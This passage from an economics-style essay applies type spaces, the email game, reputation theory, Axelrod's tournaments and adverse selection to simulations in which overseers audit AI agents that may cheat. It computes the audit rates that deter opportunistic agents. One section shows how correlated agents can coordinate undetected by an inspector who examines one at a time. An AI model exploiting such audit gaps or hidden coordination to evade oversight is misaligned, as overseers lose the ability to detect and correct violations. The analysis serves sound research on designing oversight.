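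These beliefs affect behaviour. Suppose the agent can cheat on every task, with the same payoffs as before. It gains 1 from a violation and is fined 5 if the overseer audits that task. An audit costs the overseer 1 and saves it 5 if it catches a violation. A relaxed overseer never audits, because even if every opportunist cheated, an audit would save only 0.5 on average. An alert overseer audits only if opportunists cheat more than two thirds of the time, because at two thirds an audit saves 0.3 × 2/3 × 5 = 1 on average, which is what it costs.

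If opportunists always cheated, alert overseers would always audit, and opportunists would then do better not to cheat. If they never cheated, alert overseers would stop auditing, and opportunists would do better to cheat again. In the only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, opportunists cheat two thirds of the time and alert overseers audit about 27% of tasks. An opportunist then faces an audit with probability 0.75 × 0.27, or about one in five, which makes it indifferent between cheating and not cheating.

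Now suppose the opportunist puts a 50% probability on facing an alert overseer, instead of 75%, and the overseer knows this. Everyone's payoffs stay the same, and the alert overseer still puts a 30% probability on facing an opportunist. But in the new equilibrium the alert overseer audits 40% of tasks, because deterring an opportunist takes more auditing when it thinks an alert overseer is less likely. A typology that listed only motives could not represent this difference.

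(The new belief no longer fits the table, so the two players now disagree about the odds of the lottery. Harsanyi's main theory assumes that they agree, but he also extended it to players who don't.)

### The universal type space

The table has two types per player, but Harsanyi's definition does not set the number. Meier (2006), in *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces*, asks what could justify choosing one type space over another, since a larger one might contain relevant types that the chosen one lacks.

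Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir gave the standard answer in 1985. They started from the states and built every possible first-order belief, then every possible second-order belief consistent with the first, and so on. A type in their construction is a complete hierarchy of beliefs. They proved, under some technical conditions, that these hierarchies form a type space, and that every other type space maps into it without changing anyone's beliefs. An economist who works in this "universal type space" can't leave out a type by accident.

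Pintér (2018) later relaxed the technical conditions. *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type* proves that the construction can cover every hierarchy without any assumptions about which states or beliefs are close to one another. But Meier shows that no universal type space exists if players must be able to assign a probability to every conceivable set of states.

The universal type space is too large for most practical purposes. With just two states, a first-order belief is a number between 0 and 1, a second-order belief is a probability distribution over the state and the other players' first-order beliefs, and each further order adds another layer. Nearly all applied work therefore uses a small type space, which assumes that certain things are common knowledge among the players. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

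In the two-by-two table, it is common knowledge that the overseer puts the chance that it faces an opportunist at either 30% or 10%. The table leaves out any doubt the agent might have about whether the overseer has misjudged how often warning signs are false alarms, and any concern the overseer might have about that doubt. Adding a third type of overseer, with an estimate of 50%, adds a possibility that every player must take into account, including players who consider it very unlikely.

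### The email game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed how much can depend on such assumptions. Two players must each decide whether to attack. They do well if they attack together under the right conditions, but a player who attacks alone does worse. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, retell the story with payoffs that depend on a number θ:

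| Payoff to a player who | θ = −0.4 | θ = 0.4 | θ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with the other player | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Attacks alone | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Doesn't attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attacking is a mistake whatever the other player does if θ is −0.4, and always right if θ is 1.2. At 0.4, a player should attack only if the other is more than 60% likely to attack. If θ = 0.4 is common knowledge, the game therefore has two stable outcomes in which neither player randomises: both attack, or neither does.

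In the email version, θ is −0.4 or 0.4 with equal probability, and only player 1 learns which. If θ is 0.4, player 1's computer emails player 2's computer, and each computer automatically confirms every message it receives. The network loses each message with probability one half, and the exchange stops when a message is lost. Each player sees how many messages its own computer has sent and received, and this count is its type.

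It might seem that after 20 messages the players could safely attack together. In fact no player attacks, however many messages get through:

1. If player 1 sees that θ is −0.4, it doesn't attack.
2. If player 2 has received nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that θ is −0.4 and a one-third chance that the first email got lost. Even if player 1 were certain to attack, attacking would give player 2 an average of −0.13, so it doesn't attack.
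3. If player 1 has sent an email and received no confirmation, it knows that θ is 0.4. But the email is twice as likely to have gone missing as the confirmation, so there is a two-thirds chance that player 2 received nothing and won't attack. Player 1 needs to be 60% sure of an attack and can be at most 33% sure, so it doesn't attack.
4. If player 2 has received one email but no reply to its confirmation, the same calculation applies to the confirmation. There is a two-thirds chance that player 1 is in the position described in step 3, so player 2 doesn't attack either.

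The argument extends to any number of messages. A player with a count of 20 knows that θ is 0.4, knows that the other player knows it, and so on through 20 levels, yet behaves as if θ were −0.4.

Weinstein and Yildiz then replace the −0.4 with 1.2 and change nothing else. Player 2 now attacks if it has received nothing, because θ is probably 1.2. Player 1 attacks if its email goes unconfirmed, because the chance that player 2 received nothing is two-thirds, above the required 60%. The same reasoning applies to every count, so this time everyone attacks. Players with a count of 20 have the same knowledge about θ through 20 levels in both versions, but they attack only in the second.

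The first version holds at lower loss rates than the second. If the network lost only 1% of messages, a player would put just over 50% on the earlier of the two possible failures. That is enough to prevent an attack, since nobody could be 60% sure that the other player would attack. It is not enough to force an attack, and with these payoffs the second version needs a loss rate above one third. Both versions also assume that players reason through many steps. A player with a count of 20 needs 21 rounds of reasoning to rule out attacking, so a player who stopped after five might well attack.

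### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz proved a general theorem that covers the email game. It concerns rationalizable actions, which are those that survive repeated elimination. The first round removes every action that isn't a best response to any belief a player could hold about what the others will do. Each later round does the same, assuming that the others use only the surviving actions, until no more actions can be removed. When θ = 0.4 is common knowledge, both attacking and not attacking are rationalizable.

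The theorem applies to games with finitely many players and actions. It also has a richness condition, which requires every action to be strictly best in some possible state, whatever the other players do. In the email game, the states −0.4 and 1.2 meet this condition. A player in such a state acts much like a commitment type, an agent bound to one strategy even when it would gain by deviating.

Under these conditions, if an action is rationalizable for a type from a finite type space, then for any number *k* there is another type that has almost the same beliefs up to order *k* but for which this action is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one if the new type's beliefs change slightly.

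The proof generalises the email chain. It begins with types that are certain of a state in which one action is strictly best, so they must choose that action. Next it takes an action that is the best response to some belief about the state and the others' actions. It replaces each of the others' actions in that belief with a type already shown to choose it. The resulting type has the same first-order belief about the state but only one sensible action. Repeating the step moves any difference from the original beliefs to higher and higher orders.

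If a model with a small type space allows several outcomes, learning more about the players' beliefs may never reveal which outcome to expect. A researcher could measure the first 20 orders of belief almost perfectly, and the prediction could still depend on the 21st. Economists often deal with multiple outcomes by adding a principle that selects one, such as the outcome that is best for everyone. Weinstein and Yildiz show that such a principle's only robust predictions are those that hold for every rationalizable strategy, which can be made without it. If a type has only one rationalizable action, small changes in belief don't change that action.

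The theorem implies that two predictions are robust: a relaxed overseer never audits, and an honest agent never cheats. Neither has any other rationalizable action. For an opportunist, cheating is rationalizable if it expects no audit, and complying is rationalizable if it expects one. For an alert overseer, both auditing and skipping the audit are rationalizable, depending on whether it expects cheating. The prediction that opportunists cheat two thirds of the time and alert overseers audit 27% of tasks is therefore fragile, provided that the players can't rule out an overseer that always or never audits, or an agent that always cheats or always complies.

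The theorem's idea of a small change is open to objection. Weinstein and Yildiz treat two types as close if their beliefs agree up to a high order. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris had earlier compared models by the probabilities that apply before anyone learns anything. By that standard, neither email game is close to the original, since each gives θ = 0.4 a prior probability of only one half. Their approach also changes the conclusion, because there is a nearby model in which nobody attacks but none in which everybody must attack.

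Weinstein and Yildiz accept that the older standard suits situations where a real lottery takes place and everyone knows its odds. A simulation is one, because the program draws the agents' types from a mix the modeller chose. But a real population of AI agents has no such lottery, and the modeller can know only part of what its members believe about one another. The structure theorem is therefore most relevant to whether a result about strategic agents carries over from the simulation to the population it represents.

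### Rules that work on every type space

One response is to look for rules that don't depend on beliefs. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of an interaction, such as an auction or an audit scheme, to produce a desired outcome. In *Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) argue that mechanism designers assumed too much common knowledge, and they study rules on richer type spaces instead.

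In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, a bidder who values the item at 100 should bid less than 100, by an amount that depends on what it expects others to bid. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, bidding 100 is best whatever the others do, so a seller using this rule doesn't need to know what bidders believe about one another.

Bergemann and Morris call a rule ex post if each participant's intended action remains best after it learns everyone else's type, as long as the others also act as intended. Such a rule works on every type space. They prove that, conversely, a goal the designer can reach on every type space has an ex post rule if the goal specifies a single outcome for each combination of payoffs, or if participants value money in a simple additive way and the designer can set payments freely. An ex post rule may not exist if payments must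 balance, so that the designer neither adds nor removes money. *Robust Mechanism Design* also shows that when each participant's payoff depends only on its own information, a rule is ex post exactly when the intended action is best whatever the others do.

In the audit example, the overseer can adopt a rule of this sort by publishing a commitment to audit a random 21% of tasks, whether or not it has seen a warning sign. The expected fine is then 1.05, so an opportunist complies regardless of what it thinks the overseer believes. Under the earlier equilibrium, overseers audited 13% of tasks, and agents cheated in 13%. Overseers lost an average of 0.67 per task to audits and uncaught violations, compared with 0.21 under the published rule.

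This protects the result against mistakes about beliefs but not payoffs. For example, an agent that gained 3 from a violation would cheat unless audits covered more than 60% of tasks. The result also requires the agent to trust the published rate and the overseer to keep auditing after it stops finding violations by opportunists.

### Which details of a type matter?

Other economists keep the small model and ask which of its predictions still hold approximately in nearby games. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) extends Kajii and Morris's approach to games whose players are uncertain about the state. It defines an outcome as robust if every nearby game has an outcome close to it.

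Morris and Ui's leading example has two players and two equally likely states. Both players earn 1 if they choose the same action in state 1 or different actions in state 2. Neither knows the state, so each expects to earn one half whatever they do. Morris and Ui then construct a nearby game with a small chance of a third state, in which player 1 has one clearly best action. Step-by-step reasoning from this state, like that in the email game, determines what every type does. As the chance of the third state shrinks to zero, the players come to match in state 1 and differ in state 2 every time, so each earns 1.

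Neither player can learn anything from its own information about which of the two original states has occurred. They coordinate entirely through a correlation between their types, which neither can detect alone. An inspector examining one player at a time would see an agent that knows nothing and appears to choose between two actions at random. This is an extreme version of the independence assumption discussed earlier. Each player's typical type looks almost the same as in the original model, but the players' joint behaviour is completely different.

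Morris and Ui also give a sufficient condition for a prediction to be robust. Some games have a potential function, a single quantity that rises or falls with a player's payoff when that player switches actions. If all players have the same payoffs, for example, the shared payoff is such a function. Outcomes that maximise its expected value are robust as a set, provided the analyst allows for this kind of hidden correlation. An outcome that fails this condition may still be robust.

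The universal type space keeps every distinction between types that could matter in some game, but Gossner and Veiel keep only those that matter in a given finite game. They define a strategic quotient as a condensed description of types that still determines which actions survive each round of elimination, and prove that every finite game has a unique smallest one.

In one of their examples, two players want to choose the same action, *a* or *b*, but in a bad state *b* is best regardless. After the first round, a player who thinks the bad state is more likely than not keeps only *b*, and everyone else keeps both actions. In each later round, a player with both actions either keeps them or drops *a*, and *a* never returns. A player's endless hierarchy of beliefs therefore reduces to the round in which *a* drops out, if it ever does. Gossner and Veiel prove that in any finite game, because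 dropped actions never come back, a machine with finitely many states can generate all the possible sequences of remaining actions.

In the audit game, overseers with estimates of 30% and 90% have the same strategic description as long as the opportunist puts more than 20% probability on facing them, since both auditing and not auditing then survive every round of elimination. A relaxed overseer with an estimate of 10% has a different description. Ruling out actions therefore depends only on whether the estimate is above 20%, but equilibrium predictions depend on its exact value. If alert overseers had an estimate of 90%, opportunists would cheat 22% of the time instead of 67%. Gossner and Veiel's result covers only elimination, and they note that equilibrium outcomes may depend on details their descriptions leave out.

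Analysts can also use data to decide which beliefs to include. Liang (2020), in *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians*, models players who learn from the same data but may interpret it differently. The analyst allows every belief that some reasonable way of learning could produce. In one example, a seller decides whether to pay to enter a market, which is worthwhile only if a buyer might value the item more than the seller does. If both hold the same beliefs, the seller never enters. But if they have seen only 20 past items, each with 10 relevant attributes, there is a 99% chance that the data leave room for enough disagreement to justify entering. With more data, the room for disagreement shrinks, and the prediction returns to the standard one, that the seller stays out. Liang's method therefore gives the analyst a reason to use a larger type space when players have less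 data.

### Agents that don't reason about one another

All of these results concern agents that choose their actions by working out what others will do. In the email game, each step of the argument depends on the one before it, because each player responds to its prediction of the other. If player 2 is instead scripted to attack after receiving at least one message, the argument fails. A player 1 who receives a confirmation then knows that player 2 will attack, so it attacks too, and the players achieve the coordination that two perfect reasoners can't.

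The structure theorem therefore doesn't show that simulations with scripted types are fragile. Most of SWARM's archetypes have no beliefs about what other agents believe, so there are no higher-order beliefs for the modeller to get wrong. Pickhardt and Seibold's copying taxpayers respond to what their neighbours have done, not to what they expect their neighbours to do. Results from such models can still depend heavily on which scripts the modeller wrote, but for different reasons.

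However, scripted agents can strongly influence strategic ones. Both email chains start from a player whose action is settled in advance, and a scripted agent could be that player. In a mixed population, strategic agents might change their behaviour because they think they could be dealing with a scripted agent, or because they think others think so.

The usual remedy for the Lucas critique is to replace scripted opportunists with payoff types, but this requires an assumption about what the agents believe. An opportunist that weighs a gain against an expected fine needs a belief about how likely an audit is. If the modeller gives it the true audit rate, it has nothing to work out about the overseer. If the overseer is strategic too, the modeller also has to decide what each believes about the other, which their motives alone don't determine.

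## Does the choice of types decide the result?

A commitment type can change how strategic agents behave even when it is very rare. A modeller's choice of rare types can therefore greatly affect the result, even if no agent ever changes type.

The best-known example uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, illustrate their results with these payoffs:

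| Payoff to a player who | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Defects | 1.5 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play a known number of rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last one. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Two rational players who know each other to be rational therefore defect in every round. In experiments, however, people often cooperate for a while and earn more than this theory predicts.

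### A one per cent chance of tit-for-tat

Kreps and colleagues changed one assumption. Player 2 now believes there is a small chance that player 1 is committed to tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Suppose the chance is 1%, both players have cooperated so far and 1,000 rounds remain.

1. If player 1 makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, player 2 learns that it is an ordinary player. The usual argument then applies, and both defect until the end for a payoff of 0 per round.
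2. Player 2 can cooperate until player 1 defects, and defect from then on. This earns 1,000 against tit-for-tat and at worst −1 against an ordinary player, or at least 9 on average. Player 2 must do at least this well in any equilibrium.
3. An ordinary player 1 can imitate tit-for-tat. A player using tit-for-tat never ends up more than 2.5 behind its opponent, so player 1 also does well if player 2 does.
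4. If player 1 defects, it gains at most 1.5 and then earns nothing. If it keeps imitating tit-for-tat, it can expect at least 4.48, so it cooperates.

The same comparison favours imitation whenever more than 702 rounds remain. Some equilibria still include early defections, but the limit on the number of defections doesn't depend on the length of the game. If the players avoid any equilibrium they could replace with one better for both, neither defects while more than 703 rounds remain, so in a game of 10,000 rounds they cooperate in at least the first 9,297. Kreps and colleagues expect cooperation to last longer than these limits guarantee.

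In 99 games out of 100, there is no tit-for-tat player, but the possibility of one is enough to sustain cooperation. Cooperation can survive even when player 2 knows that player 1 is ordinary, if player 1 isn't sure that player 2 knows. Beliefs about beliefs affect behaviour here too. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory and concluded that it appears to predict behaviour well (*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

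A different rare type can give a different result. Kreps and colleagues also considered a type whose payoffs make it prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative partner. If only one player might be of this type, both still defect throughout. If either might be, they can cooperate until the last few rounds in equilibrium, but they could also fail to cooperate. A modeller who represents a cooperative minority by its preferences may therefore reach a different conclusion from one who scripts it to play tit-for-tat.

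Some rare types have no effect. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the example of a chain store facing a series of competitors, who each decide whether to enter its market. A small chance that the store always fights entrants keeps competitors out until near the end of the game. But a small chance that it always accommodates them changes nothing, because competitors already expected it to accommodate them.

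### Choosing a type to fit the conclusion

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows how much freedom the choice of types gives a modeller. Its two-player theorem covers any average payoffs that the players could reach together and that leave each better off than the worst the other could force on it. For any such payoffs, the modeller can invent a rare type that makes them an approximate equilibrium outcome of a long enough game. The type can be arbitrarily rare, though a rarer one may require a longer game.

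For example, suppose a modeller wants to show that player 1 will exploit player 2. The modeller writes a five-round schedule in which both players cooperate in three rounds. In the other two, player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. With the payoffs above, player 1 averages 1.2 per round and player 2 averages 0.2. The modeller then gives each player a 1% chance of being a type that follows the schedule until someone breaks it, then always defects.

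With 5,000 rounds left, an ordinary player 2 earns 1,000 by keeping to the schedule if player 1 is the rare type. If the probability of that is 1%, the expected gain is 10, and player 2 risks losing only a few units if player 1 is ordinary. Breaking the schedule would gain player 2 at most 1.5. Player 2 therefore accepts being exploited for most of a long game. Swapping the players' roles in the schedule would support the opposite conclusion.

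This example uses the simpler of Fudenberg and Maskin's two constructions, in which a breach leads to permanent defection. Some games require a more complex rare type, which punishes a breach for a fixed number of rounds and then returns to the original plan.

The theorem shows only that the chosen outcome is one equilibrium, and the same game may have others. Fudenberg and Maskin also suggest judging an outcome by how plausible its rare type is. Tit-for-tat is a simple rule that a real player might follow, but few people would expect to meet an agent committed to a lopsided five-round schedule. A modeller can reach almost any conclusion by choosing the types, but may have trouble defending that choice.

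### A result that survives a longer list

One way to limit this freedom is to allow many rare types at once and look for conclusions that hold whichever other types are included. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found such a conclusion for a long-lived player that faces a series of opponents who each play once. The long-lived player's Stackelberg strategy is the one it would most like to commit to. If opponents assign any positive probability to a type that always plays this strategy, a sufficiently patient player earns nearly as much in every equilibrium as it would if it could commit.

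Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, illustrate this with a firm that serves a new customer in each period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer chooses a customised or a standard product. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always pays the firm more in a single period. A customer prefers the customised product only if the chance of high effort is above 50%. If the firm is certain to be ordinary, a patient firm's average payoff can be anything from 1 to 2 in equilibrium, so the theory predicts very little.

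Now suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is committed to high effort, and they can see its past effort. A firm of any type can choose high effort in every period. Each time it does, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is the committed type:

new probability = old probability ÷ probability the customer gave to high effort

Each time a customer sees high effort after thinking it no more than 50% likely, the probability of the committed type at least doubles. Six such periods raise it from 1% to at least 64%. A seventh would raise it to at least 128%, which is impossible, so there can be at most six. In general, the number of such periods can't exceed log(prior) ÷ log(threshold), which here is log(0.01) ÷ log(0.5) = 6.64.

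If the firm always chooses high effort, it therefore earns 0 in at most six periods and 2 in all the others. If it values each period 1% less than the one before, its average payoff is at least 1.88, even if those six periods come first. In equilibrium, the firm must earn at least as much as it would by always choosing high effort, so no equilibrium with a payoff near 1 remains.

The other types on the list affect when customers have doubts, but not the maximum number of periods in which they can have them. Suppose the modeller adds a type that works hard for ten periods and then stops. Customers might become doubtful in period 11, but that would count as one of the six possible periods of doubt. The prior probability of the committed type has little effect on that maximum, which would be 19 periods even if the probability were one in a million.

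This result sets a minimum for the firm's payoff but doesn't fully predict its behavior. Customers may never be convinced that the firm is the committed type, because the result only requires them to expect high effort. An ordinary firm may also do better by occasionally making less effort. Wolitzky describes a later result in which customers see only noisy signs of effort. The firm's reputation eventually disappears, even though its type is permanent, because the firm sometimes makes less effort and customers gradually learn that it isn't committed. The minimum still holds because the payoff is measured from the start of the game, when the reputation is most valuable to a firm that discounts the future.

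The guarantee depends more heavily on the opponents being short-lived. Wolitzky cites a game in which two equally patient players each earn 1 if both choose action *B* and 0 otherwise. Each might be a type that always plays *B*, yet in some equilibria both earn almost nothing. A long-lived opponent has to consider how the other player would react to a change in its own behaviour, and it can't always learn this by watching that player repeat one action.

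An AI overseer with a public record could be in a position like the firm's if it deals with a series of agents that each appear once. Adding the right commitment type might not be enough in a population of persistent agents that all try to build reputations.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The reputation guarantee also requires opponents that choose their best response. If every agent is scripted, the guarantee doesn't limit how much the choice of types affects the result. In a well-known example from around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat won, and it won again in a larger tournament with 63 entries. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it was cooperative, quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy to understand.

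In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the scores from the original tournament, which had 14 submitted programs and one that moved at random. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, and the winners of the three groups met in a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11.0% of these tournaments, while two other programs, labelled T&C and S&R, won 30.0% and 24.8%.

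This changes both the format and the opponents each program meets, so it can't isolate the effect of the entrants. Rapoport and colleagues also identify two entrants, Graaskamp and Downing, as "kingmakers" that largely determined the ranking of the top eight programs. Their published table of scores makes it possible to remove one kingmaker at a time and recalculate the averages under Axelrod's original rules:

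| Programs in the tournament | Winner | Winner's average score | Tit-for-tat's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | Tit-for-tat | 504 | 504 |
| All except Graaskamp | T&C | 514 | 498 |
| All except Downing | NY | 509 | 498 |

Tit-for-tat would not have won if either Graaskamp or Downing had been removed. It scored 597 points against each of them, close to the 600 that each player earns when both always cooperate. The Tideman and Chieruzzi program scored only 310 against Graaskamp, and Nydegger scored only 158 against Downing.

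The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first. When Rapoport and colleagues compared these eight alone, S&R won and tit-for-tat tied for last place. But in the published scores, the eight totals were within five points of each other, out of about 4,790, because nice programs cooperate with one another almost all the time. The choice between tit-for-tat and its rivals hardly matters in such a population.

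Tit-for-tat looks more robust in Axelrod's larger tournament. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the surviving code 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The programs were the same each time, so the different winners came from chance alone. Knight and colleagues then added every possible combination of up to four programs from a pool of 209 others. Tit-for-tat won between 61% and 85% of these tournaments, depending on the number added.

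But when all 209 programs competed, tit-for-tat fell out of the top 15. The best original entry, Borufsen's program, came 16th, and most of the top places went to strategies that researchers had produced by automated training. Tit-for-tat also lost its lead when only the original entries played but each move had a 1% chance of being flipped by mistake.

Knight and colleagues conclude that tit-for-tat is hard to beat when most of its opponents come from the original field. That field was unusually cooperative: players cooperated in 75% of moves. Entrants had read the results of the earlier tournament, and many designed programs that resembled tit-for-tat or worked well with it. The tournament therefore did not independently test tit-for-tat against a typical range of strategies.

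The types a simulation leaves out can affect its result as much as the types it includes. Axelrod also ran an evolutionary simulation, in which successful strategies became more common. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argues that cooperation did well in it because the restricted set of strategies had changed the game's equilibria, leaving many with full cooperation and none with full defection. In the unrestricted game, a strategy could, for example, copy tit-for-tat until the last round and then defect, and another could defect one round earlier. When Nachbar ran simulations that preserved the unrestricted game's equilibria, cooperation could flourish for long periods, but other strategies eventually exploited it and it died out.

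### Planning against a list of types

Agents inside a simulation may also rely on a list of types, like the overseer that judged whether a violator was careless or an opportunist. Albrecht and colleagues study a planner that uses such judgements to choose its actions. The planner's predictions eventually become accurate if the other agent's type is permanent and on the list, and the planner gives that type a nonzero probability from the start.

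The planner may still never learn the other agent's type. Suppose two possible types both cooperate after the planner cooperates. After the planner defects, one type has a 10% chance of switching to permanent defection and the other has a 50% chance. After the switch, both types behave identically, so the planner can predict every later move without being sure which type it faces.

Even when the list of types is complete, the starting probabilities can affect the result. Albrecht and colleagues tested ten ways of setting them in 78 two-player games. The planner's list always had ten types, including the correct one, which it often identified within three to five rounds. Yet the starting probabilities could significantly affect its payoffs long afterwards, because they influenced its opening moves, the other player adapted to those moves, and the game took a different course. Planning further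 ahead sometimes reduced this effect and sometimes increased it.

The effect of leaving out the true type depends on the task. In one example, the other agent alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the planner has to match its action once. The planner considers two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats the sequence left, right, right. Each type matches only about half of the other agent's moves. But both types go right in the second round, as the other agent does, so the planner completes the task by then.

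Now suppose the planner's only hypothesis is that the other agent alternates, starting with right. This is wrong in every round, so the planner always chooses the opposite of what the other agent does, while expecting to succeed. It never completes the task because it has no other hypothesis to turn to. Albrecht and colleagues call a list "critical" if it can trap a planner in a cycle where it believes its actions could work but other actions are needed.

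They also compare the planner with an ideal one that always knows the true types. If the list isn't critical and the planner only takes actions that the ideal planner might also have taken, the planner is guaranteed to complete the task whenever the ideal one is. A list can therefore describe other agents badly and still be good enough, as long as its mistakes don't lead to the wrong actions.

An overseer that mistakes a principled rule-breaker for an opportunist does no harm if it would suspend either one. But if it raises fines instead, it could wait forever for them to work. Albrecht and colleagues suggest adding to the list of types a model that learns from the other agent's behaviour. As its predictions improve, the overseer gives it more weight and can eventually stop relying on fines. Albrecht and colleagues also developed a statistical test that a planner can run during an interaction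 to check whether its hypothesised types fit what it observes.

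## What changes when behaviour varies continuously?

A modeller can change a simulation's result without changing its list of types, by letting agents of the same type differ from one another. Examples from auditing, markets and riots show that this variation within types can overturn a conclusion even when the average agent stays exactly the same.

### Opportunists with different prices

Each of the 20 opportunists in the population of 100 gains 1 unit from a violation. If the fine rises from 5 units to 10 and the gain stays the same, the expected fine equals the gain when auditors check 10% of tasks. That audit rate stops all 20 opportunists if they comply when they have nothing to gain.

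Now suppose that the opportunists' gains range evenly from 0 to 2 units. The average gain is still 1, but an opportunist now violates only if its own gain is more than 10*p*, where *p* is the audit rate. The number of violators is therefore:

20 × (2 − 10*p*) / 2 = 20 − 100*p*

At an audit rate of 10%, ten opportunists still violate. Stopping them all takes a rate of 20%, or twice as much auditing.

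The last column below adds a population with the same average gain but a long tail, in which most gains are small and a few are large. (The gains follow an exponential distribution.)

| Audit rate | All gains equal 1 | Gains range evenly from 0 to 2 | Long tail of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 violators | 20 | 20 |
| 5% | 20 | 15 | 12.1 |
| 10% | 0 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

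The best audit policy differs across the three populations. With identical opportunists, a 10% audit rate is enough to deter all of them, and a lower rate deters none. With an even spread, each extra percentage point stops one more opportunist, so even a little auditing helps. With a long tail, the first few points of auditing do the most good, but stopping everyone takes a much higher rate. The largest of the 20 gains averages 3.6 units, which would take an audit rate of 36% to deter.

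The agents that keep violating are the ones with the most to gain. With an even spread and 10% audits, the remaining violators gain 1.5 units each on average, so they account for three quarters of what all 20 agents could gain. If a violation does harm in proportion to what the violator gains, auditing 10% of tasks halves the number of violations but prevents only a quarter of the harm.

In Gibson and colleagues' experiment on lying, students differed in how much money it took to get them to lie, so they were more like the populations of varied agents than the population of identical ones.

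### A market that rounding keeps alive

Suppose AI agents sell a service whose quality buyers can't check in advance. A seller's quality is the probability that it completes the task, and quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across sellers. Better work costs more to provide, so a seller accepts only prices at or above its own quality. Buyers will pay 1.6 times the average quality on offer. If they could see each seller's quality, every seller could make a sale that benefited both sides.

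If all the sellers take part, average quality is 0.5 and buyers pay 0.80. Sellers whose quality is above 0.80 then leave, which lowers the average to 0.40 and the price to 0.64, and more sellers leave. At any price *P* up to 1, the sellers who stay have an average quality of *P*/2, for which buyers will pay only 0.8*P*. The price therefore falls by a fifth each time, and the market shrinks to nothing.

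Economists call this process adverse selection. Akerlof (1970) introduced it in *The Market for "Lemons"* with used cars that are either good or bad. The bad cars can drive out the good ones, but the bad ones still sell. Akerlof warned that when there are many grades, each grade can drive out the one above it until no market is left. In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is uniformly distributed and buyers value a car at 1.5 times what sellers do, yet no car sells at any price.

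A modeller who sorts the same sellers into types gets a different answer. Divide them into *K* equal groups by quality and give every seller the average quality of its group. The types then have qualities 1/2*K*, 3/2*K*, 5/2*K* and so on, and the overall average is still 0.5. If only the lowest *j* types offer their services:

- their average quality is *j*/2*K*, so buyers pay 1.6 × *j*/2*K*
- the best of them has a quality of (2*j* − 1)/2*K*

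The best type stays if the price is at least as high as its quality, which requires 1.6*j* ≥ 2*j* − 1, or *j* ≤ 2.5. So the two lowest types trade and all the others leave, however many types there are, and the share of sellers that trade is 2/*K*.

| Number of types | Qualities that trade | Price | Share of sellers that trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.125 and 0.375 | 0.40 | 50% |
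| 8 | 0.0625 and 0.1875 | 0.20 | 25% |
| No rounding | None | None | 0% |

Rounding makes sellers of the same type identical, so sellers stop leaving once only two types remain, and the market survives. In the continuous market, at any price, some sellers are good enough to be better off leaving, and their departure lowers the average quality of those who remain.

Adding a type and checking whether the result changes can miss the problem. Here, going from one type to two changes nothing, because every seller trades in both cases. If buyers instead pay 1.9 times the average quality, the same calculation gives *j* ≤ 10, so every seller trades in any model with ten types or fewer. The continuous market still collapses, because buyers will pay only 0.95*P* for what sellers offer at price *P*.

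Aiersilan and Savitt measure adverse selection in SWARM by comparing the average label of accepted interactions with that of rejected ones. But SWARM's honest agents are too similar for slightly worse ones to drive out slightly better ones.

### Insurance with two risks or many

The best-known model of competitive insurance has two types of customer. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976), customers know how likely they are to have an accident, but insurers can't tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones. Each insurer offers contracts that set both a price and an amount of cover. The market is in equilibrium if no contract on offer loses money and no insurer could profit by adding another.

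The two groups can't share a contract in equilibrium, because a rival could offer slightly less cover at a lower price. That would attract only the low-risk customers and leave the original insurer with the expensive ones. The only possible equilibrium has separate contracts. High-risk customers buy full cover at a price that matches their risk. Low-risk customers pay a lower rate but get only partial cover, limited enough that high-risk customers don't want the same deal.

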